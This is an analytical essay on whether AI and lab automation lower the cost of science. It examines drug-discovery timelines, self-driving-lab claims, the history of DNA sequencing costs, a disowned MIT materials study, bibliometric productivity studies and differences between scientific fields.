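The best-supported benefit so far is faster work before trials begin. Insilico Medicine says in *AI Meets IPF* that its projects now take an average of 13 months to choose a molecule for development, compared with an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. Choosing rentosertib took about 18 months from the discovery of its target, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, and the first human trial began 30 months after the project started.

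These are the company's own figures, and such figures can omit costs or time. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* treats with caution an estimate that rentosertib's discovery cost $150,000. The estimate covers only out-of-pocket spending and probably excludes the cost of developing the software. Critics of an earlier AI-designed molecule complained that its widely quoted timeline left out the time spent building the model, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*.

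If the 13-month figure is right, AI saves about one and a half to three years out of the usual 10 to 15. That is valuable, especially for patients with no good treatment. But rentosertib's later schedule looks much like any other drug's. Its phase 2a trial started in June 2023, and if phase 3 finishes on time, the two trials and the gap between them will have taken more than six years. Across the industry, the average gap between trials grew by three months in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Roland names patient enrolment as a major reason for longer trials, and faster chemistry doesn't speed up enrolment.

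### From 20 years and $100 million to one year and $1 million

People often claim even bigger savings for materials. The Acceleration Consortium, a University of Toronto group that builds self-driving laboratories, says on its page *Self-driving labs* that these laboratories reduce the average cost of bringing a new material to market from $100 million to as little as $1 million, and the time from 20 years to as little as one. The page gives no source for these numbers.

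Axios' 2024 article *Self-driving labs are the new AI asset* makes a similar claim. Its lower figures are a projection by Milad Abolhasani, whose group developed the dynamic flow experiments. He says self-driving laboratories could speed up the process 100 to 1,000 times and bring the cost below $1 million. Axios doesn't give a source for the 20 years and $100 million either. The 20 years may come from the US government's Materials Genome Initiative, which in 2011 put the typical path from initial research to first use at 10 to 20 years. If so, the claim uses the top of the range. The origin of the $100 million is unclear.

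The bigger problem is that the before and after figures seem to cover different work. Axios counts the 20 years from the discovery of a material to high-volume manufacturing. A self-driving laboratory mainly helps to find the material, which happens before those 20 years begin. It can also help later, for instance by finding a cheaper way to make the material, but people still have to build a factory and persuade customers to change suppliers.

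Even if the 20 years include the original search, Amdahl's law makes the claim implausible for most materials. Speeding up only the laboratory work could cut 20 years to one only if that work took at least 19 of those years, and could cut $100 million to $1 million only if it accounted for at least 99% of the cost. If the laboratory work took 5 years and became six times faster, the median acceleration in published benchmarks, the total would fall from 20 years to just under 16.

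Neither source names a material that has gone from search to market in a year for $1 million. The examples in Axios, such as quantum dots and 21 candidate materials for lasers, are laboratory results. The closest case may be the cell-free protein mixture that Ginkgo Bioworks developed with GPT-5, since the search took six months and the company already sells a version. But the mixture improves on an existing product, Ginkgo sells it in tiny amounts to other laboratories, and it needed no new factory or long safety trials. The claim is most believable for products like that, and no published evidence supports it for the average new material.

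### How much cheap discovery matters

ProMarket argues that cheaper discovery hardly matters for drugs because trials and their failures account for most of the cost. It cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. The analysis found that the molecules' advantage in phase 1 trials disappeared in phase 2, and concluded that the overall benefit was positive but modest.

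The main counterargument is that AI can also produce better candidates, which would reduce the number of expensive failures. The savings depend on which stage has fewer failures. Suppose preparing a candidate for trials costs $20 million, and phases 1, 2 and 3 cost $10 million, $30 million and $150 million per candidate, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 60%. The table shows what happens to 100 candidates.

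| | Pass phase 1 | Pass phase 2 | Approved | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 20 | 12 | $625 million |
| Free discovery | 50 | 20 | 12 | $458 million |
| Phase 1 success rises to 88% | 88 | 35 | 21 | $517 million |
| Phase 2 success rises to 70% | 50 | 35 | 21 | $464 million |

Raising phase 1 success to 88%, the rate for AI-discovered drugs so far, yields nine more drugs but lowers the cost of each by only 17%, because most of the additional drugs that pass phase 1 then fail in phase 2. Raising phase 2 success to 70% also yields nine more drugs, but lowers the cost of each by 26%. There is no good evidence so far that AI has raised phase 2 success. If it did, the savings would add to any from cheaper discovery, and with both improvements a drug would cost $369 million.

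The table also shows that ProMarket's argument can be overstated. Free discovery would save 27% here, and more once the cost of capital is included. That saving would matter to a company that spends billions on research.

Another reply is that lower costs make it possible to work on diseases that companies now neglect. Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023) describes potential for new medicines for a much wider set of conditions. Szalay, writing for the OECD, expects that this will arguably be AI's largest benefit in the long run, and notes that drugs for the most common cancers don't cover the 20% of cancers that are rare. In the example, a drug worth $500 million to a company would become worth developing if discovery were free. Drugs for rare diseases may benefit even more, because their trials are often smaller and discovery is then a larger share of the total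 cost.

Cheaper discovery makes a drug worth developing commercially only if its expected sales already come close to covering its costs. A drug for a tropical disease whose patients can pay very little might bring in $50 million, far less than the cost of the trials alone. Cheap screening, like the robot scientist Eve's work on malaria and other parasites, can give researchers more compounds to consider, but a government or charity would still need to pay for most of the testing in people. Starting with a drug that doctors already use helps more, because its safety record can replace some early trials.

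## Evidence from whole fields of science

If AI and automation make discoveries cheaper, whole fields should eventually make more discoveries for the same money. No published study seems to have measured this reliably.

Discoveries are hard to measure because they aren't standard units. Finding the gene behind a rare disease and inventing a new way to edit genes each count as one discovery, although the editing method may be worth far more. Researchers therefore tend to count papers, patents or citations, but a team can double its paper count by splitting each paper in two.

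Laboratories that adopt AI may also differ from those that don't. For example, if well-funded laboratories buy robots first, laboratories with robots will publish more than others even if the robots do not help.

Total spending can mislead too, because it can rise when tests get cheaper and laboratories run more of them.

### What happened when DNA sequencing became cheap

DNA sequencing is the best precedent because a human genome is a standard unit with a long price record. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds. According to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, sequencing a genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and around $500 in the latest data. In October 2026, the instrument maker Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a system that it says can sequence a genome for $60, though that figure may not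 include everything NHGRI counts.

Most of the fall came from new instruments. Until October 2007, NHGRI's figures were for machines that read fairly long pieces of DNA, a small number at a time. From January 2008, they were for machines that read millions of short pieces at once. The price of reading a million letters of DNA fell from about $1,000 in 2004 to $0.10 in 2011, and later to about $0.01, according to Biocompare's *Cutting the Cost of Sequencing*. The 10,000-fold fall between 2004 and 2011 happened before deep learning was common in biology.

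Software still mattered, because it has to work out where each short piece belongs. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* explains that the prices since 2008 apply when researchers already have a reference genome to match the pieces against. The first human genome, which provided that reference, was far more expensive. The newer machines have to read each part of the genome about 30 times on average, compared with 6 times for the older ones, so the price of a genome fell less than the price per letter.

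Cheap sequencing led to discoveries that nobody could have afforded at $95 million per genome. In 2010, researchers found the gene behind Miller syndrome, a rare disorder, by sequencing the protein-coding DNA of four patients. That year, a draft of the Neanderthal genome also showed that most people outside Africa have some Neanderthal ancestors. During the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories sequenced millions of virus samples to track new variants.

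Total spending on sequencing didn't fall with the price per genome. UK Biobank, a British health study, has sequenced the genomes of about half a million people. At $500 each, that would cost $250 million, more than two and a half times the price of one genome in 2001. Research spending per new drug also kept rising until about 2010, even as sequencing got cheaper.

One reason is that reading a genome is much easier than understanding it. A person's DNA differs from the reference in millions of places, most of them harmless. NHGRI's price leaves out the work of finding and interpreting these differences. In August 2026 Human Longevity (2026) began selling a clinical-grade genome to the public for $599. If sequencing costs $60, making it free would save the customer only about 10%.

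AI may help more with interpreting DNA than it did with sequencing it. When a cell uses a gene, it makes an RNA copy, cuts out some parts and joins the rest. A mutation can disrupt this process and cause disease. Illumina's *Introducing SpliceAI2* describes a model that predicts the joined-up RNA directly from the DNA. The company trained it on hundreds of thousands of RNA sequencing samples, which would have been unaffordable with the old machines, so the model depended on sequencing becoming cheaper first.

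Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that NHGRI originally collected its prices to manage its own sequencing programmes. No similar record seems to exist for discoveries made in self-driving laboratories. Researchers would need to start one now, and include failed campaigns, to see a comparable trend in ten years.

### The materials study that MIT disowned

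In November 2024, a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student at MIT, seemed to provide the missing evidence. It described a US company with more than 1,000 researchers that had introduced an AI tool for finding materials. The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* lists the claimed gains for teams with the tool: 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations.

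The paper attracted a lot of attention because it seemed to show gains in a real company that made physical products. Two of MIT's leading economists praised it, and the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

In May 2025 MIT announced that, for this paper, it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) says that an internal review followed concerns about the paper's integrity, and that the author had left the university. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two economists thanked in the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussion. The preprint site then removed the paper, citing doubts about the data and incomplete ethics approval, according to an editor's note from The Atlantic.

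Student privacy laws prevent MIT from disclosing the outcome of its review, so it hasn't said what was wrong with the data, and the figures can't be corrected. If the paper had only exaggerated a real effect, it might be reasonable to assume a smaller gain, say 20% instead of 44%. But if the data can't be trusted at all, they are no better evidence for 20% than for zero. Forecasts that rely on the paper need other evidence.

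### AI users publish more papers

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later accepted by *Nature*) is the largest remaining study, covering 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. It used a language model trained to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI. The model identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75%. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior researchers who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years earlier than those who didn't.

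These differences are probably much larger than the effect of AI. Hao and colleagues identify AI users by their papers, so prolific scientists have more chances to count as users. If every paper had a 1% chance of involving AI, whoever wrote it, a scientist with 3 papers would have a 3% chance of counting as a user, and one with 30 papers would have a 26% chance. AI users would then look more productive even if AI had no effect. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which strengthens the case for an effect, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

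"AI" also has a broad meaning in this study. The most common methods include principal component analysis, a statistical technique more than a century old. The results therefore provide little evidence about today's language-model agents.

Team size is the study's closest measure of cost. AI papers had 5.6 authors on average, compared with 6.9 for other papers, mostly because they had fewer junior researchers. A team 19% smaller would have a lower wage bill if the work were otherwise the same, but many AI papers analyse existing data, which needs fewer people in the laboratory anyway.

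Studies of language models also have trouble identifying who uses them. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of AI writing in the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints. It assumed that authors adopted a language model when their first flagged abstract appeared. Compared with similar authors who had no flagged abstracts, adopters' output after that date was 36% higher in a collection dominated by physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% higher in biology and 60% higher in the social sciences.

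Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that this way of dating adoption produces an apparent increase in output by itself. Suppose authors write two papers a month on average and a program flags 20% of papers at random. The month before an author's first flagged paper can't contain any flagged papers, and this is more likely in a month when the author wrote few papers. In a simple model, authors average 1.6 papers in that month and then return to their usual 2, so their output seems to rise by 25% although their underlying rate hasn't changed.

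Renault and colleagues repeated the analysis with flags unrelated to language models. The average results, converted to percentages, were as follows.

| What counted as adopting a language model | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| An abstract with signs of AI writing | 43% |
| An abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find" | 45% |
| A randomly chosen paper | 35% |
| An abstract with signs of AI writing, before ChatGPT existed | 12% |

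In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the bias is real but argue that it doesn't explain the whole increase. Authors flagged by their detector were still 13% to 20% more productive than authors whose papers were flagged at random at the same rate, depending on how strict the detector was. With their most cautious comparison group, the difference was 7%. They don't claim that language models caused the difference.

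The reply is convincing within its scope. Language-model users probably increased their output more than other authors, but by much less than the original figures suggest. The data also end in June 2024, so they cover early chatbots rather than agents that can run experiments.

More recent data also show researchers publishing more papers with little change in journal ranking. In the social and behavioural sciences, researchers who wrote with AI published roughly 0.46 more papers each in 2025, while the average ranking score of their journals rose by about 1% (*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, 2025). *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reviews this kind of research and concludes that it doesn't yet establish how much of the extra output is due to AI.

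These studies all count publications, and none measures the cost of research. Language models can increase publication counts just by making papers easier to write. Suppose a biology project needs two years of experiments and one month of writing. Halving the writing time would shorten the project by 2%. Faster writing could therefore explain a 53% rise in biology preprints only if the authors had a backlog of unpublished results or did little laboratory work.

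Evidence from companies is also limited. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* cites a survey in which about 90% of firms reported that AI had made no measurable difference to their productivity in three years. But the survey covers business in general, so it doesn't measure AI's effect on research laboratories. Blekhman also notes that computers took more than a decade to raise measured productivity, because companies first had to reorganise their work.

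### Whether AI narrows research

Cheaper research is less valuable if everyone uses it to study the same topics. To compare the range of topics in papers that used AI with the range in other papers, Hao and colleagues mapped each paper to a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar topics close together, and measured how widely samples of papers were spread. Samples of papers that used AI were spread 4.63% less widely than samples of other papers, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of the over 200 subfields studied. Papers that used AI were most common on topics with plenty of data.

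The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers were less than 1% of the total, so science as a whole has not narrowed by that much. The effect would become noticeable across science only if AI papers replaced a large share of the others. It could then matter a lot for experimental research, because a laboratory that chooses topics with plenty of existing data avoids measurements that nobody has made yet.

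Other evidence suggests the opposite. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, analysed more than a million publications and scored their creativity by combining measures of novelty and citations. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to score in the top 10% for creativity. Papers that used existing AI tools scored highest for combining old ideas in unusual ways, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem were more likely to introduce new terms.

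Both findings can be true. If a hundred teams each applied a new kind of neural network to the same protein database, every paper would combine ideas in an unusual way, but all the teams would be studying the same proteins.

The effect may also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes it cheaper to work close to existing knowledge, so scientists do more incremental research. Only highly capable AI leads them to explore further from what is known. If these models are right, studies of older AI tools are a poor guide to how AI agents will affect research.

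### More papers and more progress

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* that more output can hold science back. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but they argue that progress stayed constant or slowed. In one survey they cite, scientists rated Nobel-winning discoveries from later decades about as important as earlier ones, although far more people now work in science.

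They also cite a study by Bloom and colleagues that comes closer to measuring how much research effort progress takes. It compared the number of researchers with improvements in computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy, and found that each researcher contributed less over time. The study came out in 2020, so it doesn't show whether recent AI has changed the trend.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that overproduction of papers may be part of the cause. Scientists can read only so many papers, so when the number grows, they pay more attention to work that is already famous and less to new ideas. Universities also reward researchers for publishing often, which discourages risky projects that would yield one paper at most. AI makes it easier to produce papers but doesn't give anyone more time to read them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is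 causing the traffic jam.

They also expect AI to add errors. Mistakes in the use of machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields before generative AI became common. Other laboratories can waste money by building on the affected results.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that many experimental searches don't depend on other scientists' attention. If a company finds a catalyst that makes alcohol at half the cost, it can use the catalyst even if nobody reads the paper. They partly accept this, saying that practical results may matter more than human understanding in areas such as materials synthesis. Their argument is stronger in basic research, where a discovery is useful mainly when other scientists build on it.

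The evidence for a slowdown is also weaker than it looks. One study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite measures how much a paper disrupts its field by whether later papers stop citing the older work. They themselves point out that AlphaFold was not disruptive by this measure. The measure could easily miss other progress made with AI too. And if the remaining problems are getting harder, progress might have slowed even more without new tools.

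A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that the essay discusses the language models of mid-2025, while forecasts of rapid progress are about much more capable future systems. Better systems could also help with the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor mention projects that use AI to find errors in papers, and would like to see more such tools.

### How the fields compare

An average for all of science would hide large differences between fields. The table gives rough ranges for a single test in each field, and many experiments fall outside them.

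| Field | Price and speed of one test | Ease of automation | Clarity of the goal | Cost of validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical formulation | Cents to tens of dollars; minutes to hours | High, mostly liquids | High, such as yield or colour | Moderate: stability and larger batches |
| Protein engineering | Cents to tens of dollars; hours to days | High, liquids in standard plates | High if the test measures the right function | Low for a laboratory enzyme, very high for a drug |
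| Solid materials | Tens to hundreds of dollars; often a day or more | Medium, because powders are awkward | High for performance, lower for whether a material is new | High: durability and manufacturing |
| Animal and cell biology | Dollars and days for cells; often thousands of dollars and months for animals | Medium for cells, low for animals | Often low, since the aim is to explain something | High: repeats, other models, sometimes people |
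| Clinical research | Often millions of dollars; months to years | Low, apart from analysing samples | High once doctors agree on an outcome | Very high: large trials |
| Astronomy and particle physics | Millions to billions of dollars for the instrument, little for another analysis | High for collecting and sorting data | High for a known signal, low for surprises | Low with existing data, very high if it needs a new instrument |

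Formulation and protein engineering are easier to automate because robots handle liquids well. In an essay on robot scientists for the OECD, King, Peter and Courtney estimate that adopting a standard plate size made laboratories a hundred to a thousand times more productive. Machines built for that size can pass plates to one another. Solids are harder to handle because a robot may have to weigh out milligrams of thousands of different chemicals, many of them sticky.

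Drug chemistry is difficult for the same reason. Companies can screen huge numbers of existing compounds automatically, but they usually have to make improved versions by hand, and optimising a compound typically takes several years. King and colleagues therefore expect better design software to have limited impact unless robots can also make and test the molecules.

Much of the time in animal research is spent waiting. Blekhman points out that breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and that some diseases appear only as the animals age. A start-up called Capable says it can go from designing a drug to experimental data in 24 hours, including tests in mice. AI drug design is only one of six parts of its system. The company also built its own animal facility, got its procedures approved in advance and keeps vets on standby, which saves time but adds fixed costs.

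Automating one step of clinical research can achieve little when other steps take most of the time. Machines already do most blood analysis, but researchers still have to recruit patients and wait to see whether they get better.

In astronomy and particle physics, one large instrument produces data for thousands of researchers. AI can get more discoveries out of data that somebody has already paid for. In 2017, for example, researchers used a neural network to find an eighth planet around the star Kepler-90 in existing data from the Kepler space telescope.

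Better analysis can also reduce the need for new data. Suppose a year of running a particle collider produces a signal 4 standard deviations above the background, and physicists require 5 to claim a discovery. Statistical significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, so they need (5/4)² = 1.56 times as much, or almost seven more months of running. An algorithm that separates the signal from the background well enough to reach 5 with the existing data would save that time.

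But faster analysis hasn't removed people from particle physics. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who notes that computers transformed some of the field's main tasks while people continued to do a large share of the important work. Software also can't recover discarded data. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva produces up to about a billion collisions a second, far more than its computers can store, so software has to select almost immediately which ones to save. If researchers train that software only on known particles, it may discard evidence of a new one.
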